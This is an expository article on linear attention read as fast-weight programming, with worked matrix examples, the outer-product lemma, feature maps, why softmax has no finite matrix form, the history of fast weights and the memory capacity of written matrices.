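# Linear attention as fast-weight programming, and trained linear layers as attention over their training examples

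## Background: weight matrices, attention and training by gradient steps

A language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and gives a probability for each possible next token. The network represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The two main operations on these vectors are multiplication by a weight matrix and attention. Training sets the entries of the weight matrix, which then stay the same for every text. Attention mixes the vectors of different tokens in proportions that depend on the text.

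Linear attention, a simplified form of attention, gives the same output as a weight matrix built by summing outer products of the vectors it attends over. This equality can be read in two ways. Linear attention can be seen as a layer whose weights, called fast weights, are written by the network while it processes a prompt. A linear layer trained by gradient descent can also be seen as attention over its own training examples, which is called the layer's dual form. Both readings need only a few definitions and a short proof.

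### Linear layers and two products of vectors

A linear layer maps an input vector $x$ to the output $Wx$, where $W$ is a weight matrix. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ multiplies the $j$-th number of the input and adds the result to the $i$-th number of the output. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2\cdot 0.5 + 0\cdot 1 \\ 1\cdot 0.5 + 3\cdot 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

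A layer in a practical network usually includes more than the product $Wx$. Alasmary (2026), in *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm*, writes a full layer as $Wx + b$, where $b$ is a vector of biases, followed by a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. Appending a constant 1 to every input turns $b$ into one more column of $W$. The nonlinear function cannot be absorbed this way, so it stays outside the linear layer. Everything below about linear layers concerns $Wx$ alone.

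The dot product of two vectors with the same number of entries is the sum of the products of their matching entries, $k \cdot q = k_1 q_1 + k_2 q_2 + \dots$, written $k^\top q$ in matrix notation. It is positive when the vectors point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are orthogonal (at right angles) and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. Its magnitude also grows with the length of either vector, so a long vector can have a large dot product with $q$ even if it points only roughly in the same direction.

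The outer product takes two vectors as well but gives a matrix. Write $v$ as a column and $k$ as a row, and $v k^\top$ is the matrix with $v_i k_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$. With $v = (2,1)$ and $k = (1,0)$ it is

$$v k^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying such a matrix by an input $q$ gives $(v k^\top) q$, which equals $v (k^\top q)$ because the brackets in a matrix product can be moved. The dot product $k^\top q$ is a number, so the output is always $v$ scaled by that number. The example matrix turns any input $(a, b)$ into $a$ times $(2,1)$.

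### Attention and the transformer block

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) describes attention as a function of a query and a set of key-value pairs, where the query, keys and values are all vectors. The output is a weighted sum of the values, and the weight on each value depends on how well its key matches the query.

In a language model the stored items are the tokens so far. Three linear layers produce the vectors: as Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, set it out, a token with vector $x_t$ gets the query $q_t = W^Q x_t$, the key $k_t = W^K x_t$ and the value $v_t = W^V x_t$, and training fixes the three matrices. The layer then takes the dot product of the current query with every key, which gives one score per token. The softmax function turns the scores $s_1, \dots, s_T$ into weights,

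$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_T}},$$

and the output is $\alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_T v_T$. Softmax weights are all positive and add up to one, so this is a weighted average of the values. The exponential also sharpens it, since a modest lead in score becomes a larger lead in weight.

Vaswani and colleagues divide the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ before applying the softmax, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. If the entries of $k$ and $q$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, and they suspected that large scores push the softmax into regions where its gradient nearly vanishes. The factor can be absorbed into the query, so the formulas below omit it.

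Unnormalized linear attention leaves out the softmax altogether. Each weight is the plain dot product, with no exponential and no division by the total:

$$\text{output} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t \,(k_t \cdot q).$$

The weights can now be negative and need not sum to one, so the result is a weighted sum but generally not an average. This is a disadvantage when the layer needs to pick out a single item from many. But each item's contribution no longer depends on the other items' keys, as it does in softmax attention, where every key enters the denominator.

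A transformer, the network design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced and that most language models use, is a stack of blocks. In the decoder-only version behind OpenAI's GPT series, each block has an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. The attention layer moves information between token positions. The feed-forward layer works on each position separately, and consists of two linear layers with a nonlinear function between them:

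$$\text{FFN}(x) = W_2 \max(0,\, W_1 x + b_1) + b_2.$$

The function $\max(0, \cdot)$, known as ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero. In the original model, $W_1$ expands a vector of 512 numbers to 2,048, and $W_2$ reduces it back to 512. A residual connection adds the input of each of the two layers to its output, and a normalization step keeps the vectors from becoming too large or too small.

The block contains six linear layers: $W_1$ and $W_2$, the three projections that make queries, keys and values, and a fourth projection after attention. A fact about linear layers applies to each of these matrices separately, but not to the feed-forward layer as a whole, because of the ReLU between $W_1$ and $W_2$.

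### One gradient step on one example

Training adjusts the matrices to reduce a loss $L$, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. Linear regression has a formula for the best weights, but a network of nested nonlinear functions does not, as Alasmary explains. Training therefore uses gradient descent, which computes how the loss would change with each weight, then moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate $\eta$ controls the distance.

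For a linear layer this step has a very simple shape. Let $y = Wx$ be the layer's output on one example, and let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$, that is, the vector whose $i$-th entry says how fast the loss rises as $y_i$ rises. The weight $W_{ij}$ enters the output in one place only, the sum $y_i = \sum_j W_{ij} x_j$, where it multiplies $x_j$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i \, x_j .$$

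These are the entries of the outer product $\delta x^\top$, so the vectors $\delta$ and $x$ determine the whole gradient for one example, even though it has one entry per weight. In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained small auxiliary networks to turn a raw gradient into a better-targeted correction of a language model. For a $d \times d$ matrix, a network that took the full gradient would need $d^2$ inputs, or about 100 million in models where $d$ is around 10,000. Their networks took the two vectors instead, which reduced the inputs to $2d$, or about 20,000.

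The step itself subtracts $\eta$ times the gradient. It is convenient to fold the minus sign and the learning rate into the vector, as Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, do, and to define the error signal $e = -\eta\,\delta$. Then

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + e\, x^\top .$$

Backpropagation computes $\delta$ for every layer, starting from the loss and working backwards. In the last layer, $\delta$ comes directly from the difference between output and target. In earlier layers, it combines the errors from later layers, passed back through those layers' weights. So $e$ depends on the rest of the network and the current state of all the weights, but it always enters the matrix in the same way.

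A small case shows what the update does. Take a layer with $W$ equal to the identity matrix, input $x = (1,2)$, target $(2,2)$ and half the squared error as the loss. The output is $(1,2)$, so $\delta = (-1, 0)$, and with $\eta = 0.1$ the error signal is $e = (0.1, 0)$. The step gives

$$W_{\text{new}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

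On the same input, the layer now returns $(1.5, 2)$, halfway to the target. On the input $(2,-1)$, which is orthogonal to $(1,2)$, it returns $(2,-1)$, as before. On any input $q$, the output changes by $e\,(x \cdot q)$. This expression resembles attention, with the training input as the key and the error signal as the value.

When a gradient step uses several examples, their outer products add up. If the loss is an average over $m$ examples, each error signal includes a factor of $1/m$. In a transformer, the sum also runs over token positions, as Mitchell and colleagues note, because the same matrix acts on every token. A training text of a thousand tokens can therefore add a thousand outer products to one matrix.

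### The lemma

Both halves of the subject now meet in one statement. For any keys $k_1, \dots, k_T$, any values $v_1, \dots, v_T$ and any query $q$ of the right sizes,

$$\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t k_t^\top\Big)\, q \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t \,(k_t \cdot q).$$

The left side is a weight matrix applied to an input, and the right side is unnormalized linear attention. Multiplying out the bracket gives $\sum_t (v_t k_t^\top) q$, and regrouping each term as $v_t (k_t^\top q)$ completes the proof. The equality is exact and holds for any vectors, even if the keys are not orthogonal or some are identical. Irie and colleagues, who state the result in this form, call the proofs trivial.

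Take two pairs, $k_1 = (1,0)$ with $v_1 = (2,1)$ and $k_2 = (0,1)$ with $v_2 = (0,3)$, and the query $q = (0.5, 1)$. By the matrix route, one first adds the outer products,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix},$$

and this is the matrix from the first example above, which turned $(0.5, 1)$ into $(1, 3.5)$. By the attention route no matrix appears. The dot products are $k_1 \cdot q = 0.5$ and $k_2 \cdot q = 1$, and the output is $0.5\,(2,1) + 1\,(0,3) = (1, 3.5)$.

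The two forms give the same outputs but do not hold the same information. The matrix has four entries no matter how many pairs are added to it, while the list of pairs grows with each one. Different lists can also produce the same matrix. For example, the keys $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ with the values $(1,2)$ and $(1,-1)$ give the same matrix as before, but on the same query their attention weights are $1.5$ and $-0.5$ instead of $0.5$ and $1$. Because the finished matrix can be written as attention in infinitely many ways, we have to know how it was built to say that it is attention over these particular pairs.

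The lemma does not cover softmax attention. With the same numbers, softmax attention gives the two values weights of about 0.38 and 0.62, so its output is about $(0.76, 2.24)$. If the query is doubled, any fixed matrix must double its output, and the matrix above gives $(2, 7)$. Softmax attention gives about $(0.54, 2.46)$, whose first entry is smaller than before. So no matrix assembled from the pairs beforehand can reproduce softmax attention for every query.

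### Information from the prompt and information from training

A language model can draw on both its prompt and its weights to answer a question. If the prompt says that a meeting has moved to Thursday, the model can find the day there, but if the prompt only asks for the capital of France, the model has to rely on its weights. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) uses the term "parametric knowledge" for what a model acquires in training and holds in its weights, as distinct from knowledge supplied by the context.

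Some researchers instead distinguish contextual from parametric knowledge by behaviour. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) classifies whatever in the output follows from the input text as contextual and everything else as parametric, explicitly making no assumption about storage. The two conventions can disagree. If a prompt states that Paris is the capital of France, the answer "Paris" is contextual by the behavioural test, even if the model would have given it without that statement. The lemma is about storage, so the relevant distinction is between what is stored in the weights and what is supplied in the prompt.

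An ordinary transformer clearly separates its weights from the vectors it computes from the context. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that when a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning, its parameters are frozen and only the vectors passing through the network change. The keys and values are discarded with the context. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) draws the same contrast using fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data. A fine-tune is one fixed update to the weights, whereas a context memory starts afresh with each context and doesn't change the weights.

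By the lemma, both kinds of information have the same form. If the attention is linear and unnormalized, the prompt contributes $\sum_t v_t (k_t \cdot q)$ to the layer's output, with one pair $(v_t, k_t)$ for each token so far. A linear layer trained by plain gradient descent from initial weights $W_0$ outputs $W_0 q + \sum_t e_t (x_t \cdot q)$ on an input $q$, with one pair $(e_t, x_t)$ for each training input. In both cases, the information can be stored as a matrix or as a list of pairs.

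The vectors in the two sums have different origins, though. A value from the prompt is a projection of a token's vector, made by a matrix that is fixed after training. An error signal is a correction suited to the weights at one training step, and later steps changed many of those weights.

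## Linear attention as a layer whose weights are written during inference

Language models use causal attention, which covers only the tokens up to the current position. The pairs in the lemma therefore arrive one at a time, and each new token adds one outer product to the matrix.

### Writing and reading the matrix

Put all keys so far into the columns of a matrix $K_t$ and all values so far into the columns of $V_t$. The output of softmax attention is then

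$$y_t = V_t\,\mathrm{softmax}(K_t^\top q_t).$$

The product $K_t^\top q_t$ is a column of $t$ scores, one for each stored key. Without the softmax, the regrouping behind the lemma applies:

$$y_t = V_t\,(K_t^\top q_t) = (V_t K_t^\top)\, q_t .$$

The bracket on the right is the sum of the outer products $v_\tau k_\tau^\top$ over all positions $\tau$ up to $t$. Call it $W_t$. The sum up to position $t$ is the sum up to $t-1$ plus one more term, which gives

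$$W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad W_0 = 0, \qquad y_t = W_t\, q_t .$$

The first equation writes to the matrix and the last one reads from it. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) derives both equations this way.

The two pairs from the earlier worked example leave the matrix with rows $(2,0)$ and $(1,3)$. Suppose a third token has the key $(1,1)$, the value $(1,-1)$ and the query $(1,0)$. Its write gives

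$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and reading with the query returns $(3,0)$. Attention over the three pairs has the weights 1, 0 and 1, and its output is $(2,1) + (1,-1) = (3,0)$ as well.

The layer has two sets of weights. The trained matrices that produce the queries, keys and values, $W^Q$, $W^K$ and $W^V$, are slow weights, which stay fixed during inference. The entries of $W_t$ are fast weights, which change with every token. A fast weight programmer is a network whose slow weights produce the updates to its fast weights. Gradient descent affects the fast weights only indirectly, by adjusting the slow weights so that the fast weights they produce help predict text.

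Substituting $k_\tau = W^K x_\tau$ and $v_\tau = W^V x_\tau$ separates the two contributions:

$$W_t = W^V \Big(\sum_{\tau=1}^{t} x_\tau x_\tau^\top\Big) (W^K)^\top .$$

The middle factor contains everything from the prompt, and the outer two contain everything from training. The order of terms doesn't affect a sum, so shuffling the tokens would leave $W_t$ unchanged if their vectors stayed the same. Word order can affect $W_t$ only if the token vectors already encode it, either from an added position signal or from earlier layers.

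Without softmax, a list of keys and values that grows without limit can do no more than one matrix of fixed size. Irie and Gershman take this as a sign that softmax makes the longer list useful, because its sharp retrieval can pick one item out of a very long list. The identity therefore applies to networks trained without softmax. Deleting the softmax from a trained transformer would give a layer that fits the equations above, but its outputs would differ from those the model was trained to produce.

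### Feature maps and the division

There is a compromise between softmax attention and the plain version. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, kept the division by the total and replaced only the exponential. In softmax attention, $e^{k \cdot q}$ measures how similar a key is to a query, and in principle any non-negative measure could take its place. They chose measures of the form $\phi(k)\cdot\phi(q)$, where the feature map $\phi$ is applied to each key and query before the dot product. The output becomes

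$$y_t = \frac{\sum_{\tau} v_\tau\,\big(\phi(k_\tau)\cdot\phi(q_t)\big)}{\sum_{\tau} \phi(k_\tau)\cdot\phi(q_t)} = \frac{W_t\,\phi(q_t)}{z_t\cdot\phi(q_t)},$$

with two running sums in place of one:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t\,\phi(k_t)^\top, \qquad z_t = z_{t-1} + \phi(k_t).$$

Their feature map replaces each entry $x$ with $x+1$ if $x$ is positive and with $e^x$ otherwise, so every feature is positive. They preferred it to ReLU because ReLU has a gradient of zero for negative inputs, and those entries would contribute nothing to weight updates during training.

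The numerator is still a linear layer with weight matrix $W_t$ and input $\phi(q_t)$, so the lemma applies with $\phi(k_\tau)$ as the keys. It is not linear in $q_t$, because $\phi$ is nonlinear. The division is a second, mild departure from a linear layer, because it scales the whole output vector by one number, which changes the vector's length but not its direction. With positive features, the division also makes the attention weights sum to one, so the output is again a weighted average of the values.

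The normalizing vector $z_t$ can also be stored in the weight matrix. If we append a constant 1 to every value, each write gains an extra row equal to $\phi(k_t)^\top$, and these rows sum to $z_t^\top$. One linear layer then produces both the numerator and the denominator, and the only step outside it is dividing by the last entry of its output.

The normalized form need not behave like softmax. With the first two pairs of the example and the query $(0.5, 1)$, the feature map of Katharopoulos and colleagues gives weights of about 0.48 and 0.52, where softmax gave 0.38 and 0.62. Doubling the query moves the softmax weights to about 0.27 and 0.73, but the feature map's weights only to 0.47 and 0.53. Both sets of weights sum to one, but this feature map lacks the exponential's ability to concentrate weight on the best match.

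Schlag and colleagues also warn that dividing by $z_t \cdot \phi(q_t)$ may cause instability, because $z_t$ is a sum of positive vectors and grows with every token. They instead divided each feature vector by the sum of its entries, and found that this made the division by $z_t \cdot \phi(q_t)$ unnecessary in language modelling. Implementations that keep the denominator usually add a small constant to it. Zhang, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* that the recurrent and attention forms are exactly equal only if this constant is zero, both running sums start at zero and the denominator is not zero.

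Many later designs leave out $z_t$. Irie and Gershman call the version without it an "unnormalized linear transformer" and report that later work found the normalization unnecessary in practice. The feature map they now recommend multiplies each number by its sigmoid (a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1), then scales the vector to length one. Its features can be slightly negative, so the weights need not form an average. Current models in this family are therefore closer to the bare identity than the 2020 model was.

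### Why softmax attention has no such matrix

If a suitable $\phi$ could reproduce the exponential, softmax attention would itself have a fast weight matrix. Expanding the exponential as a power series gives

$$e^{k\cdot q} = 1 + (k\cdot q) + \frac{(k\cdot q)^2}{2} + \frac{(k\cdot q)^3}{6} + \dots$$

Each term by itself has a finite feature map. The square, for example, is $(k\cdot q)^2 = \sum_{i,j} (k_i k_j)(q_i q_j)$, a dot product between all pairwise products of the key's entries and all pairwise products of the query's. For keys with $D$ entries, the square needs $D^2$ features and the cubic term needs $D^3$, and the series has infinitely many terms.

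No other map with finitely many features can reproduce the exponential exactly either. Suppose that $m$ features were enough to reproduce $e^{kq}$ when keys and queries are single numbers. For the $m+1$ keys $0, 1, \dots, m$ and any $m+1$ different queries, the similarities form a square matrix with one row per query. The row for query $q$ is $1, a, a^2, \dots, a^m$, where $a = e^q$. This is a Vandermonde matrix, and it has full rank $m+1$ because the $a$'s are all different. But a matrix of dot products between vectors with $m$ entries has rank at most $m$, so no finite $m$ is enough. The same holds for longer keys and queries, since they can all lie along one axis. Dividing by the total doesn't change the result, because it only multiplies each row by a nonzero number, which leaves the rank the same.

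For a single prompt with $N$ tokens, $N$ features are enough. Let the features of a query $q$ be $e^{k_1\cdot q}, \dots, e^{k_N\cdot q}$, and let the matrix have the values as its columns. But computing these features requires every key, so we still have to store the full list of keys and values.

Katharopoulos and colleagues therefore say that linearizing exact softmax attention is infeasible. A recurrent neural network (RNN) carries a state from each step of a sequence to the next, and a usable one needs a finite state. The title *Transformers are RNNs* thus holds for softmax models only in theory, with an infinitely large state. Stopping at the square is possible, and Katharopoulos and colleagues cite earlier work in which a polynomial similarity did as well as the exponential. But with 64 entries per key, this takes 4,096 features, and they calculate that it requires less computation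 than softmax only when the sequence is longer than $D^2$, here also 4,096 tokens. Other groups approximated the exponential with randomly chosen features. That approximation becomes exact only with infinitely many features, and Irie and Gershman say that such methods do not perform well in practice.

### A growing list against a fixed matrix

During inference, a softmax model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a key-value cache. If keys and values have 64 entries each, the cache for one attention computation holds $128t$ numbers after $t$ tokens. The matrix $W_t$ and the vector $z_t$ together hold $64 \times 64 + 64 = 4{,}160$ numbers at any sequence length, as long as $\phi$ does not enlarge the keys. The cache is smaller up to 32 tokens, but at 100,000 tokens it holds 12.8 million numbers, about 3,000 times as many as the matrix and vector.

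Softmax attention compares each new query with every stored key, so the time per token also grows with position, and the total for $N$ tokens grows as $N^2$. With the matrix, each token requires one write and one read of fixed size, so the total grows as $N$. Irie and Gershman note that the "linear" in "linear transformer" refers mainly to this linear growth in time.

Katharopoulos and colleagues trained matching models of both kinds. Two of the tasks were generating small images pixel by pixel, and a third was speech recognition. Bits per dimension measures how well a model predicts each pixel, and the phoneme error rate is the percentage of speech sounds it gets wrong. Lower is better for both.

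| Task | Measure | Softmax | Linear | Speed of the linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Bits per dimension | 0.621 | 0.644 | 317 times as many images per second |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Bits per dimension | 3.47 | 3.40 | About 4,460 times as many images per second |
| Speech recognition | Phoneme error rate | 5.12 | 8.08 | About 3.3 times as fast per pass through the training data |

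The two largest speed figures partly reflect the table's softmax model, which ran on a standard implementation that recomputed keys and values for every pixel instead of caching them. Katharopoulos and colleagues measured a caching version separately. Much of the linear model's throughput also came from its small memory, which let a single graphics processor generate 10,000 digits at once. On the photographs, the linear model scored slightly better because training time was fixed at one week, and it made three times as many passes through the data in that time.

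The speech result shows the clearest loss of quality, with an error rate more than 50% higher than that of softmax attention. Irie and Gershman also conclude that the original linear transformer performs well below the softmax transformer in practice. How much of this gap comes from the matrix's limited capacity depends on what the written weights can store.

Training raises a different problem. The recurrent form works through a sequence one token at a time, which wastes hardware built to do many multiplications at once. The attention form handles all positions in parallel but takes quadratic time. Because the two are equal, a program can switch between them partway through a sequence, and current implementations do. They cut the sequence into chunks. For chunk $n$, with its queries, keys and values as the columns of $Q_n$, $K_n$ and $V_n$, Irie and Gershman give the outputs as

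$$Y_n = W_n Q_n + V_n\big(K_n^\top Q_n \odot M\big), \qquad W_{n+1} = W_n + V_n K_n^\top .$$

$W_n$ is the weight matrix written by all earlier chunks, $M$ is a matrix of ones and zeros that blocks attention to later tokens, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The formula uses a weight matrix for the earlier chunks and attention for the current one. Processing tokens in chunks also saves memory, because plain backpropagation through the recurrence would store a separate copy of the weight matrix for every token.

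### From fast weight controllers to linear transformers

The weight matrix written during inference is about three decades older than the linear transformer, and two of its ingredients are older still. Schlag and colleagues trace input-dependent weights to Christoph von der Malsburg's 1981 work, and list several memories built from outer products, including those of Teuvo Kohonen (1972) and John Hopfield (1982). In those memories, a fixed rule linked patterns that the designer supplied, and no network learned by gradient descent what to write.

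Schmidhuber (1991), in *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, described a system in which a slow network changes the weights of a fast network at each step. Both networks receive the same input, and the fast network produces the answer. The simplest design needs one output of the slow network for every fast weight, which soon becomes too many. Schmidhuber instead gave the slow network one output for each unit where a fast connection starts and one for each unit where a fast connection ends. Each weight changed by the product of the outputs for the two units it connects. Together, these changes form an outer product, with the first group of outputs as the key and the second as the value. For a $d \times d$ matrix, the slow network needs $2d$ outputs instead of $d^2$.

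The experiments were tiny, with three weights in each fast network. In one, the system received a stream of events A, B and C and had to switch its output on when B occurred for the first time since the last A. The version with one output per weight learned this within 300 steps, and the outer-product version within 800. In the other, the system had to remember in which of three slots a driver had parked, while irrelevant inputs changed at random. The version with one output per weight learned this within 6,000 steps. The results show that gradient descent can train such a system, but they are little evidence of how well it works with larger networks.

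Schmidhuber developed the method as a way to store information. The journal paper that followed, *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories* (1992), presents it as an alternative to recurrent networks and suggests that a single weight might hold information that would otherwise occupy a whole unit. *Reducing the ratio between learning complexity and number of time-varying variables* (Schmidhuber, 1993) introduced a recurrent version and, according to Schlag and colleagues, already discussed "internal spotlights of attention".

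The algebra that connects such a matrix to attention appeared in Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016), in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*. They added fast weights to a recurrent network with state vector $h(t)$ and the update

$$A(t) = \lambda A(t-1) + \eta\, h(t)h(t)^\top ,$$

where $\lambda$, usually 0.95, makes old writes fade and $\eta$ sets the strength of new ones. Applied to a vector $h$, the matrix returns $\eta\sum_\tau \lambda^{t-\tau} h(\tau)\,(h(\tau)\cdot h)$. This is unnormalized linear attention over past states, with each state serving as both key and value, and with a discount for age. Ba and colleagues called the two "exactly equivalent" and made practical use of the fact. Every training sequence has its own fast matrix, which makes it awkward to process many sequences together, so they stored the list of past states and never built the matrix.

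They tested the network on strings such as "c9k8j3f1??c", where the correct answer is 9, the digit that followed the letter c. With 20 recurrent units, the network had an error rate of 1.81 per cent, compared with 60.81 per cent for an LSTM, the standard recurrent design of the time. With 100 units, neither made any errors. So the fast weights helped most when the ordinary state was too small to hold the pairs.

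Four years later, Katharopoulos and colleagues reached the same equations by starting from the transformer and trying to make it more efficient. They described the result as a recurrent network. Schlag and colleagues then compared the two lines of work and claimed a formal equivalence "apart from normalisation", meaning $z_t$ and the division, which the systems of the 1990s did not have.

The 1991 system also differs from linear attention in two smaller ways. Schmidhuber's update passed every weight through a squashing function that kept it between 0 and 1, and the fast network read the raw input instead of a separate query. Schlag and colleagues set the squashing function to the identity and add the query. Removing the squashing matters for the lemma, because a matrix squashed after every write is no longer a sum of outer products. The write itself is exactly the same as in 1991: a trained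 network produces two vectors and adds their outer product to the weights of another network.

Irie and Gershman use this framework to classify sequence models. Several have the form $W_t = \lambda_t W_{t-1} + v_t\,\phi(k_t)^\top$ and differ mainly in the decay $\lambda_t$, which is constant in RetNet and computed from the current input in Mamba-2. The identity holds for both, because the decay only scales down each stored value by the product of all the later $\lambda$'s, much as in the network of Ba and colleagues. Other models change the write so that it corrects what the memory already holds, which does more to the values than rescale them.

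### How a written layer differs from a trained one

Once written, $W_t$ multiplies a query exactly as a trained matrix multiplies an input, but it is much more restricted than a typical trained layer.

Each token adds a matrix of rank one, so after $t$ tokens $W_t$ has rank at most $t$. At the first position, every query returns some multiple of $v_1$. After ten tokens, all outputs lie in the span of the ten values, and any query orthogonal to all ten keys returns zero. A trained layer, by contrast, usually starts from a random matrix, which normally has full rank.

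The written matrix is also small. Attention layers split their queries, keys and values into several shorter vectors and run a separate attention computation, called a head, on each set, so each head writes its own matrix. The digit model of Katharopoulos and colleagues had vectors of 256 numbers and eight heads per layer, each with keys and values of 32 numbers. A layer of that model has $8 \times 32 \times 32 = 8{,}192$ fast weights, while the slow matrices that produce its queries, keys and values have $3 \times 256 \times 256 = 196{,}608$ entries. Placed along the diagonal, the eight small matrices form one $256 \times 256$ matrix in which seven-eighths of the entries are always zero.

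The fast layer is a single matrix with no nonlinear function, so it resembles one of the two matrices in a feed-forward layer rather than the whole layer. This restriction comes from linear attention, not from fast weights in general. *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* notes that the original formulation allowed a fast network of any architecture, and tests versions with recurrence in the slow and fast networks. Although the layer is linear in the query, it is not linear in the prompt. Each term of the output multiplies a value, a key and a query, which are all linear in the token vectors, so without $\phi$ and the division, doubling every token vector multiplies the output by eight.

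A linear transformer resets the written matrix to zero before each new sequence, so only the slow weights carry over. Schmidhuber's online experiments had no marked episodes and no resets, so traces of old events could disturb later ones, and the slow network had to learn to overwrite those traces.

The last difference is how each update is computed. Irie and Gershman show that the additive write is a gradient step, with a learning rate of 1, on the loss $-v_t^\top W \phi(k_t)$, whose error signal is $v_t$. In ordinary training, the error signal shrinks as the layer's output approaches the target. The additive write does not depend on what the matrix already returns, so if the same key arrives twice with different values, the layer stores both and returns their sum.

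## What the written weights store, and whether they work as a memory

Two keys interfere whenever their dot product is not zero, and storing two values under the same key is the extreme case. A matrix of fixed size has room for only a limited number of keys that do not interfere with each other.

### Crosstalk

Suppose a matrix contains the additive writes of the pairs $(k_1, v_1), \dots, (k_n, v_n)$, and the query is one of the stored keys, $k_i$. The read-out has two parts:

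$$W k_i = v_i\,(k_i\cdot k_i) + \sum_{j\neq i} v_j\,(k_j\cdot k_i).$$

The first term is the wanted value $v_i$ multiplied by the squared length of its key, so it equals $v_i$ if all keys have length one. The sum is the crosstalk, the error that the other stored keys cause when they are not orthogonal to the query.

In the background example, the keys $k_1=(1,0)$ and $k_2=(0,1)$ are orthogonal, so reading $k_1$ returns exactly $v_1=(2,1)$. Now add a third pair with $k_3=(0.6, 0.8)$, which also has length one, and $v_3=(1,0)$. The matrix becomes

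$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.6 & 0.8 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Reading $k_1$ now gives $(2.6, 1)$, because the result includes 0.6 of $v_3$. Reading $k_2$ gives $(0.8, 3)$ instead of $(0, 3)$. The new pair has the largest error. Reading $k_3$ should give $(1, 0)$ but gives $(2.2, 3)$, because the result also includes 0.6 of $v_1$ and 0.8 of $v_2$.

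In two dimensions, a third key cannot avoid this. Suppose several nonzero keys are mutually orthogonal and $c_1k_1+\dots+c_mk_m=0$. Taking the dot product with $k_i$ leaves $c_i\,(k_i\cdot k_i)=0$, so $c_i$ must be zero. The keys are therefore linearly independent, and a space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ linearly independent vectors. If 64 nonzero keys with 64 entries each are mutually orthogonal, a 65th nonzero key must overlap with at least one of them.

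This limit comes partly from the matrix and partly from the additive rule. In the example, $k_3 = 0.6k_1 + 0.8k_2$, so any matrix that returns $v_1$ and $v_2$ correctly must return $0.6v_1+0.8v_2=(1.2, 3)$ for $k_3$, whatever rule produced it. But if the keys are linearly independent but not orthogonal, some matrix returns every value exactly, and the additive rule usually produces a different one.

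Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, compare the additive sum with the least-squares solution, the matrix with the smallest total squared error over all stored pairs. With the keys and values as the columns of $K$ and $V$, and with enough keys to span the space, the solution is

$$W = V K^\top (K K^\top)^{-1}.$$

Linear attention keeps $VK^\top$ and leaves out the inverse, so it ignores how the entries of the keys vary together. Wang and colleagues conclude that it is an optimal linear memory only when the keys are orthogonal and have length one. For the three pairs above, least squares gives the matrix with rows $(1.94, -0.08)$ and $(0.1, 1.8)$, whose total squared error is 4.52, compared with 11.44 for the additive sum. However, least squares takes more computation because the inverse changes with every token.

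### How many pairs a matrix can hold

Schlag and colleagues measured the limit directly. Each sequence contained between 20 and 600 key-value pairs, all with different keys, followed by one of the keys as a query. The layer had to return the matching value. Because the query came last, the layer could not store only the pair it would need. Gradient descent trained the slow weights that produced the keys, so the network could learn to spread its keys as far apart as the space allowed.

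The keys had 64 entries. With the feature map of Katharopoulos and colleagues, which leaves that number unchanged, the layer began to make errors at about 60 pairs. Schlag and colleagues also tried their own feature map, which enlarges the keys. In two dimensions, it turns a key $(a,b)$ into four features: $\max(0,a)\max(0,b)$ and the three products obtained by changing the sign of $a$, $b$ or both. Only the feature for the key's quadrant can be nonzero, so keys from different quadrants become orthogonal. Versions of this map turn 64 entries into 128, 256 or 384 features, and with each version, errors began as the number of pairs approached the number of features.

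The match between the number of features and the point of failure is strong evidence that the layer works as a memory of the predicted size. Softmax attention did better than every feature map, although it had trouble converging fully with more than 500 keys. Random features that approximate the exponential did not reach zero error in any run.

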